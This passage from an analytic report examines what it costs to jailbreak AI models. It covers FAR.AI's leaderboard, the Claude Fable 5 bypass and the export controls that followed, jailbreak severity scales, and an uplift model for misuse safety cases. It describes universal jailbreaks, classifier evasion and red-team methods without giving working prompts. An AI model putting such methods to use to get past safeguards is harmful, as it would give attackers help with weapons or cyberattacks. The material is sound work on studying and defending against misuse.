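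An integrator has to decide which of these people to expect, and the attackers' access matters as well as their skill. FAR.AI's attacker connects to the model directly and can write parts of the input, such as the standing instructions, that an app's users normally can't. The same attack might therefore cost more through GOV.UK Chat than it cost FAR.AI. But the integrator's own instructions and documents might introduce a weakness that FAR.AI never tested.

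FAR.AI has also used its tests to set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack of the tested kinds reliably produces practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would make it relevant to a team like the Government Digital Service.

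The standard works better for ruling models out than for approving them. FAR.AI calls it a floor and says that passing doesn't make a model secure. FAR.AI based it on defences that other developers already use, so it compares a provider with its competitors and doesn't measure the harm an attacker could do. It also covers only weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI reasons that a model with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere, because developers have worked hardest on these areas. But a model could refuse every request about nerve agents and still be easy to talk into racist abuse, which is the more likely problem for a government help service.

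### Plain requests and attacks

It would be useful if models that behave well with ordinary users also cost more to break, because ordinary behaviour is much easier to measure. FAR.AI's data offer a small test of this. Before using any jailbreak, FAR.AI put each of the 360 harmful requests to each model ten times in plain words. Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the requests, Gemini and Sol on one each, and Claude on none. Although Gemini and Sol did equally well here, 249 of the 1,500 attacks then worked on Gemini and none worked on Sol.

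MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, has made a similar comparison across many more models. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark scores each system under standard conditions and again under attack. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the benchmark uses the same criteria both times. MLCommons calls the drop between the scores the Resilience Gap. None of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as in its ordinary safety rating.

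Some drop is expected, since people write jailbreaks to make models fail. But the result was so consistent that an integrator who has seen only an ordinary rating should assume the model will do worse under attack, even if the provider is careful. A model with a larger gap can still be the safer one. For example, a model that falls from 95% to 80% is safer in both conditions than one that falls from 60% to 58% (invented scores).

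MLCommons bases the ordinary AILuminate rating for text systems on 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of risk, written as a naive user might write them. Such requests are rare in real traffic, so the rating, like the error rates on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Neither AILuminate score includes an attacker's budget, so the gap between the two can't replace an estimate of what a jailbreak costs.

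### Why a cost bound ages

If a provider leaves a model and its safeguards unchanged, the cost of the cheapest known way to break them can fall but not rise, because attackers keep their old methods and add new ones. Once someone automates or publishes a method that used to take an expert an afternoon, others can use it for almost nothing. FAR.AI says the building blocks of some of its successful attacks took about fifteen minutes to find with an ordinary web search. Automated search has since lowered costs that developers first measured with human testers.

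FAR.AI's figures can also fall when attackers have learned nothing new. The formula multiplies by the price of an attempt, so if a provider halves a model's price, the dollar cost of breaking it halves too.

The result of a failed search also becomes outdated. The 0.3% limit applies to a toolkit from July 2026, and one new technique could produce a set of attacks of which 20% succeed. If the cost of breaking an unchanged model halved every three months (an invented rate), a bound of $14,200 would fall below $900 after a year, and a safety case that still quoted the original figure would overstate the bound by a factor of sixteen.

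Providers do change their safeguards, though, and jailbreaks can become harder to find. Davies, an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. AISI had still broken every system it tested. He credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

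Providers can make those repairs only if they hear about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Such a provider might not learn that its cost to break has fallen sharply, in which case its customers wouldn't either.

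A new model version can raise or lower the cost of finding a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology weaknesses that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but its announcement still lists only the four July models, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

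A more recent independent tracker, launched in December by Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, reports attack success rates, not prices. Its prompt-injection test allows up to 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, failing 2.3% of the time, while an open model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. Google's result doesn't show that it has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because resisting planted instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are different skills. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

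## Claude Fable 5: a dispute over what counts as a break

The cost to break a model's safeguards depends on what counts as a break. FAR.AI defined a break for its own tests with its 75% threshold. Anthropic and the American government had no agreed definition in June 2026, when researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. The government restricted the model three days after its release, and customers lost access for almost three weeks. Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify the restriction.

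### The claims at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic warned in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that models this capable could substantially help attackers, so the case for a public release depended largely on the classifiers around Fable 5.

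When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure is an ordinary-use rate, but it counts sessions in which the safeguards were triggered, rightly or wrongly, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 counted bad answers. Anthropic conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that it might block some harmless requests at first.

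Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a much lower figure that is easy to confuse with the 5%. In a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of those sent through the API. That test probably doesn't count a request that Opus 4.8 answers as a refusal, so the 5% is more relevant to an integrator that pays for Fable 5 because it needs the stronger model.

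Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card gives reasons for caution about this result. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds. The testers attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and they could neither automate their attacks through the API nor rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

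Some specialists got further. AISI tested the final safeguards, and Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. How long they needed depended on what they wanted from the model.

| What the testers obtained | Effort they reported |
|---|---|
| Answers to single questions about hacking | AISI needed a few hours |
| Several steps of a longer attack, some of the time | AISI needed about two more days |
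| A complete exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a method it already had |
| A universal jailbreak | No tester found one |

AISI cautioned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. The table still shows how much the cost of a break depends on how it is defined. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour for expert time, the five days come to about $8,000. FAR.AI later estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a universal jailbreak would cost the kind of attacker it considers more than $14,000.

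Anthropic itself forecast that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is unusually close to a full attacker contract because it specifies both the attacker and the effort, but Anthropic didn't say which row of the table it covers. The company probably meant universal jailbreaks, which it goes on to discuss, and the testing before launch is consistent with that reading. If the forecast covered answers to single questions, AISI had already disproved it.

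There is better evidence that Fable 5 resists a curious user who copies a jailbreak from a forum. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests about hacking, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Amazon researchers found a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of their report. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access. The requirement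 included "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets access to a technology inside the United States.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models kept running. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

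On 26 June the department let a listed group of organisations regain access to Mythos 5 without a licence, after assessing "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), presumably the danger that a model reaches people who shouldn't have it. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

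Press reports differ on how long the episode lasted. The controls lasted 18 days (Cybersecurity News, 2026), and customers were without Fable 5 for nearly 19. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days for the controls alone, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* rounds down to two weeks.

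### Whether the bypass was a break

Lutnick cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology when an adversary's military could use it for intelligence. According to Cybersecurity News, Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers raised the worry about jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarises the government's reasoning that if someone can jailbreak a leading model into producing attack tools, those abilities could reach the wrong hands.

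This argument deserves some weight. Anthropic itself had said that such a capable model needed strong safeguards before the public could use it, so a way through them was bound to alarm officials. AISI had also taken only two days to go from getting single answers to getting several steps of an attack. An official who read the Amazon report couldn't be sure that the method was limited to the flaws it described.

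Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that Fable 5 had done nothing with it that other models couldn't do. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit. If that is right, an attacker who used the Amazon method would have gained nothing over using a weaker model.

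The comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report but weaker evidence about the method, because results on easy flaws don't show whether the method would have worked on hard ones. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, but its post doesn't describe the tests behind this claim, and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

Anthropic's own rules also make the exploit harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. The company sorts requests about hacking into four groups and intends its classifiers to block everything in two of them. These are "prohibited use", which includes writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which covers work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as developing exploits. The other two are "low-risk dual use", which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and "benign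 use", which includes ordinary debugging. It therefore appears that the safeguards should have stopped the exploit, even if any model could have written it. Anthropic judged the incident by what the attacker gained and called it routine defensive work, but someone who judged it by what the classifiers are supposed to block could reasonably call it a failure.

The two sides also disagreed about procedure. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. According to a July report by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey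 Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that no other agency had formally reviewed the order or needed to.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and later agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports this fairly, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. But Anthropic is the only public source for this judgement, and it gave no hours, success rates or description of the attackers, so an integrator can't use it to estimate a cost to break.

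In June, a public red-teamer known as Pliny caused a similar argument by posting what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. People use the word "jailbreak" both for talking a model out of a refusal and for getting a dangerous request past a separate classifier, which is harder.

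### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but preferred that to withholding the model's other abilities from the public.

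An invented example shows how this links the two parts of the guarantee. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks any request above a threshold. A million requests arrive, and 100 of them are disguised requests for help with a real attack. Anthropic can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attack requests missed | Average tries an attacker needs |
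|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 20 (20%) | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 (1%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50,000 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 100 |

The last column assumes that each try is independent. If a try costs the attacker $20, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average cost of one success from $100 to $2,000. It also blocks 49,000 more harmless requests.

As the threshold falls, more harmless requests are blocked for each additional attack stopped. Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more attack requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 per attack. Moving from 0.5 to 0.2 stops only four more attacks and blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each. A provider can therefore make its attacker figure look better by making its ordinary-use figure worse, and an integrator that sees only one of them can't tell whether this has happened.

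The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can unlock. Suppose a disguise lowers the score of any request by 0.3. A request for an exploit that normally scores 0.7 then scores 0.4, so the classifier lets it through with a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it with a threshold of 0.2. A search for well-known flaws that normally scores 0.45 would drop to 0.15 and get through even at the lower threshold, but this does little harm. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category, where the attacker gets past the classifier without reaching the behaviour it exists to prevent.

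The margin does not stop a strong disguise. If a disguise lowered every score by 0.8, a ransomware request scoring 0.9 would fall to 0.1 and pass at any of the three thresholds. Such a disguise would be a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic would have to detect it by other means, such as monitoring, or train a better classifier.

Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages rather than from a single score. A small program first screens all traffic using the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Long tasks are harder to screen because a single step may look innocent. On one hacking benchmark, with nobody trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

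A better classifier can in principle improve both figures by separating harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. Anthropic trained a new one in response to the Amazon report and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6, this figure covers only an attack the company had already studied. According to Anthropic, the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which makes the service worse for ordinary programmers.

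### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before.

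The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It is the scale's version of uplift. The top score goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
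- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero.

The four scores add up to an initial level. Anthropic can raise the final level above this but can't lower it. It might raise the level when a jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, for example, or when no quick repair exists. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, however broad, easy or widely known it is.

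By this rule, the Amazon bypass would rate 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. The rule therefore settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, which isn't surprising, since Anthropic drafted the scale three weeks later. The rule is still well supported, because repairs take staff time and often block more harmless requests. A company that treated every bypass as an emergency would soon have a worse product and little extra safety.

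The same jailbreak can get a different rating at a later date because the baseline, meaning what other tools can already do, has changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and so would the rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

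The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but it makes ratings a poor guide to the total danger. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies in turn each release a model 10% better at hacking than the one before. A jailbreak of any one model gains an attacker at most 10% over what was already available, so it might score close to zero. The fifth model would still be about 61% better than the original baseline.

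The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If an attacker can get some kind of help from Grok 4.5 with one of the $58 jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds little. Weak safeguards at one company can therefore lower the severity of jailbreaks at other companies, even though the attackers are no less dangerous.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

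The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The framework also covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic was involved in the new one. The Forum kept the four axes, slightly renamed, and the moving baseline, which includes what the black market offers as well as legal tools.

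The Forum scores each of the four axes from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The framework combines the two pairs of scores into a final rating from low to critical.

| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
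| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The largest change is probably in how much capability gain counts. In Anthropic's draft, a gain of zero stops the scoring, and any higher gain is added to the other three scores. Each score runs from 0 to 3, so a well-known trick with a gain of 1 and full marks elsewhere would total 10, while a secret method that unlocked everything the model can do for one target might total only 3. The Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum rating, which should keep the trick from being rated critical and the secret method from being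 rated negligible.

The top mark for capability gain also has a new meaning. In Anthropic's draft, it depends on whether the output would help an expert, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's test is easier for developers to run, because they can switch off their own safeguards and measure the difference, much as OpenAI did on CyberGym. Outsiders who can't access the unprotected model would have to trust the developer's comparison.

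The Forum describes version 1.0 of the framework as a work in progress, advises against relying on it yet, and has set a deadline of 21 December 2026 for comments. Kumari says in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks. An integrator shouldn't yet accept a low rating from the Forum's method as evidence in a safety case.

The Forum also stresses that jailbreaks scoring zero can still be harmful, and expects companies to handle them through their ordinary policies. Neither scale measures the damage a jailbreak does to an integrator's product. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data or an unauthorised automated action. A jailbreak that teaches an attacker nothing new about hacking could score zero and still make a company's assistant reveal customer records.

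### What integrators had to absorb

A company that had moved its product to Fable 5 in the first three days lost the model on a Friday evening with no notice. A two-part guarantee doesn't cover this, because both parts describe a running model. The suspension came from a bypass that would rate 0 on Anthropic's own scale, so an integrator couldn't have predicted the suspension from either figure.

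Integrators could have prepared for the suspension, though. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and it was already answering in place of Fable 5 whenever the classifiers intervened, so a careful integrator needed to test its product with both models from the first day. An integrator that had done so could have treated the suspension as a fallback in every session, with a weaker product but the same safety argument. Integrators that used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer for its return because Anthropic restored its own services first.

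The model returned with the same name but a different classifier, so test results from June no longer applied. The launch figure of under 5% was for the old classifier. In its post on the return, Anthropic gives no new figure but says that blocks in routine coding had become more common. It also says that the classifiers may change again in response to feedback. An integrator would have to rerun its tests after each change, and might notice the change only when customers complained.

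The guarantee against attackers also places the greatest burden on integrators whose honest work most resembles an attack. A benefits helpline would seldom handle requests that fall within the safety margin, while a company that reviews code for security flaws would handle them all day. By the r/s rule, if fewer than 5% of all sessions trigger a fallback, a group that makes up 4% of sessions could trigger one in every session.

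Fable 5 also came with a data retention requirement. To detect new jailbreaks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. An integrator that has promised its customers faster deletion would have to change that promise or use another model. GOV.UK Chat's team would have to consider this retention period before moving to a Mythos-class model, since people tell the chatbot about their benefits and visa problems.

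The classifiers aren't designed to stop every attack that worries integrators. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from making Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions an integrator writes for its product. Integrators should therefore assume that users can read the prompt, and should keep passwords and private data out of it. The cybersecurity classifiers also don't cover fraud and scams, although other safeguards may, so a bank can't treat Fable 5's record against hackers as evidence that the model won't help with fraud.

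After the suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the American government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its post contains no similar promise to integrators, who would need to know that the cost to break had fallen to decide whether to restrict their own products. They would also need a new figure for each new model, and by December iAfrica was listing Fable 5.2 among the current models.

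## A misuse safety case: from cost to break to risk

The severity scales that came out of the Fable 5 dispute rank jailbreaks. A provider deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm to expect, given the effort required to break its safeguards. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, published a method for estimating that harm. Their hypothetical developer measures how long a red team needs to evade the safeguards and converts the result into expected harm per year. The method also helps answer the serious objection that two-part guarantees mean nothing for the worst harms.

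### A price with no limit on harm

Hardly anybody asks a chat assistant for help with a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in ten million was for such help and the model answered every one in full. The provider could switch off all its safeguards and still truthfully promise fewer than one such failure in a million requests. Almost any model therefore meets the ordinary-use part of the guarantee for hazardous uplift, so a buyer learns nothing from that part.

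The cost to break depends on the safeguards, but it doesn't limit what happens after a break. Suppose a provider guarantees that a break costs at least $14,200, which was FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it couldn't jailbreak. If a hundred people each spend $15,000, break the safeguards and build weapons, the guarantee still holds. The figure doesn't measure how many people would pay that much, or how much closer to a weapon the answers would bring them. The sum isn't large either, since the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model may have almost $30,000.

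Researchers have made related complaints about safety testing in general. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that testing emphasises benchmarks and red-teaming, and want researchers to measure how much more able a person is to cause harm with a model than with conventional tools. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats attack success rates as a measure of safety only under a stated model of who attacks and how.

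### Turning red-team hours into a curve

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* had already recommended five steps for developers to follow when testing safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. AISI wants outsiders to collect or check some of the evidence.

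A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how many hours of resistance are enough. When UK AISI introduced the Clymer paper in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it asked which measures of a safeguard to use and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer begins with a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of one route to harm, and keeps the set from the staff who build the safeguards. Red-team members try to get the requests answered in any order and any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots each tester's fulfilled requests against time spent, combines the curves and extends them to longer periods. The result is E(r), the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to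 get r requests answered.

E(r) is more informative than a single cost to break. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after ten weeks, E(r) is about ten weeks however many requests follow. If every request needs a new trick, E(r) keeps growing, and a long project takes much more effort than a short one.

Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their record. A second team measures that time by getting past the identity checks and opening new accounts. For example, if a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts that each take six hours to replace, the developer records 70 hours (invented figures).

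The developer must also make sure that the testers try hard. It pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and hires nobody with shares in the company, since shareholders would profit from the model's release. Without these measures, long break times could come from a lazy red team rather than a strong safeguard.

### Four equations

The next step is the uplift model. It counts "attempts", in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the chosen route. The developer needs these quantities:

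- a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a success.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no AI assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded one.
- Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per week with an unguarded assistant.

In slightly simplified notation, the equations are:

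(1) U = R_post − R_none

(2) R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

(3) R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Equation 1 defines uplift as the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without it. Equations 2 and 3 multiply the share of attackers who spend each amount of time by their chance of success, and sum over all amounts of time. Equation 4 links the red team's work to the risk. An attacker who has made r requests has spent r/Q weeks on the project and E(r) weeks on evasion. That attacker has made as much progress as someone with an unguarded model would make in r/Q weeks.

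Equation 2 in the published paper has p_pre where the version above has p_none. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define the existing risk as the risk if nobody deploys the assistant, and p_none would otherwise appear in none of their equations. As printed, the equation subtracts the unguarded model's risk from the guarded model's, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would seem to make the world safer than it was before the model existed.

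The inputs vary in quality. The red team measures E(r), and the developer estimates p_pre and Q from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Experts estimate everything else, including how many people would try. Human uplift trials are one source of evidence for the success curves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials as comparing people who have access to a model with a control group that doesn't.

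### Fifty attempts a year

Suppose, for example, that novices make 50 attempts a year, and that 60% of the novices spend 4 weeks on the project, 30% spend 12 weeks and 10% spend 50 weeks. Evading the safeguards takes 10 weeks, whatever the attacker asks for afterwards.

| Time spent | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
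| 4 weeks | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 15 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 50 weeks | 5 | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The last column follows from equation 4. The 4-week attackers run out of time before they get past the safeguards. The 12-week attackers have two weeks left, which gives them no chance of success even with an unguarded model. The 50-week attackers have 40 weeks left, which gives them an 8% chance of success on the unguarded curve.

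The unguarded model adds 0.6 expected successes a year and the guarded model adds 0.2, so the safeguards remove two-thirds of the uplift. The guarded model still adds an average of one success every five years. If each killed 1,000 people, the model would cause 200 expected deaths a year, which few people would accept. The sample objective in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows a yearly chance of one in ten million for an event of that size. With 50 attempts a year, the model could then add only about two in a billion to the average attempt's chance of success. No red team could measure such a small difference directly, so the developer would need to show that evasion costs practically every attacker more than the model is worth to them.

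All the remaining uplift in the example comes from the five most patient attackers. If there were ten, the uplift would double. Experts have to guess how many there are, and even a good red team can't help them with that.

### Comparing the cost with the saving

The reply to the charge of meaninglessness is that uplift is itself saved effort. Without AI, the patient attackers need 50 weeks to reach a 4% chance of success. With the unguarded model, they need about 21 weeks if we interpolate linearly between the given points, so the model saves them about 29 weeks. If evading the safeguards takes 10 weeks, they still save about 19. If it takes more than about 29, they would reach 4% sooner without the model.

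An attacker gains no uplift if breaking the safeguards takes longer than the AI model would save. The time needed to break them can therefore limit harm, provided that somebody has estimated how much time the AI model saves. In the example, safeguards that took eight weeks to evade would stop the 12-week attackers, and safeguards that took 29 weeks would stop everyone. Clymer and colleagues note that experts might sometimes see without equations that jailbreaking takes longer than it saves, in which case the developer doesn't need the full risk model.

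This reply works only for the second part of the guarantee. The ordinary-use rate still gives a buyer no information about hazardous uplift, so a provider should leave it out of the argument about uplift. The provider also has to measure the attacker's time, which the uplift model needs and FAR.AI's dollar prices leave out.

Equation 4 can also overstate the benefit of safeguards. If evasion took 30 weeks, the patient attackers would have 20 weeks left and a 3.7% chance of success, less than the 4% they had without AI. The calculated uplift would be negative because the equation assumes that attackers keep using a model that slows them down. Some might, but a cautious developer would assign each attacker the higher of their chances with and without AI.

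### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". The second column below gives one way each assumption could make the estimate too low.

| Assumption | How the estimate could be too low |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks | The model leaves out quicker attacks altogether |
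| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | A helpful assistant might encourage more people to try |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers might share methods |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It might also make each success more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They might concentrate on whatever gets through most easily |
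| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Someone running automated software might use thousands |

The design of the red-team test partly makes up for the fifth assumption, since testers can try the easiest requests first. The second assumption looks the most doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, points out that a model's help with planning could change both how many people can carry out an attack and how many attacks each can complete in a year. If the guarded model in the example raised the number of attempts from 50 to 75 in the same proportions, expected successes would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The uplift would double, even though the safeguards were no easier to break.

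The independence assumption matters less than it seems, because the expected number of successes is the sum of the attempts' chances of success, whether or not the attempts are linked. Sharing matters because it raises each attacker's chance of success.

### Shared jailbreaks and slow repairs

Suppose someone posts a working universal jailbreak online. The attackers in the example can then evade the safeguards without effort, and expected successes return to 0.8 a year, the rate without safeguards. Three-quarters of the increase comes from the 12-week attackers, whom the safeguards had stopped completely. The patient attackers were already putting in the effort to break the safeguards, so they gain less. For the same reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers who publish findings consider whether the details would greatly reduce the effort, expertise or resources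 that others need.

Clymer and colleagues accept that safeguards will weaken after release, so they add three policies. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the developer's threshold. It keeps a red team working after release, with access to forums, social media and black markets, so the team can find or buy what a novice could. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or restricts access to the model.

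Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month rule with a simulation in which novices start their attempts at random times and the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. An attacker who is partway through keeps their progress and continues at the speed the unguarded model allows. With the paper's sample settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month repair would have come in time. That result depends on the settings and on where the developer puts its threshold, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary.

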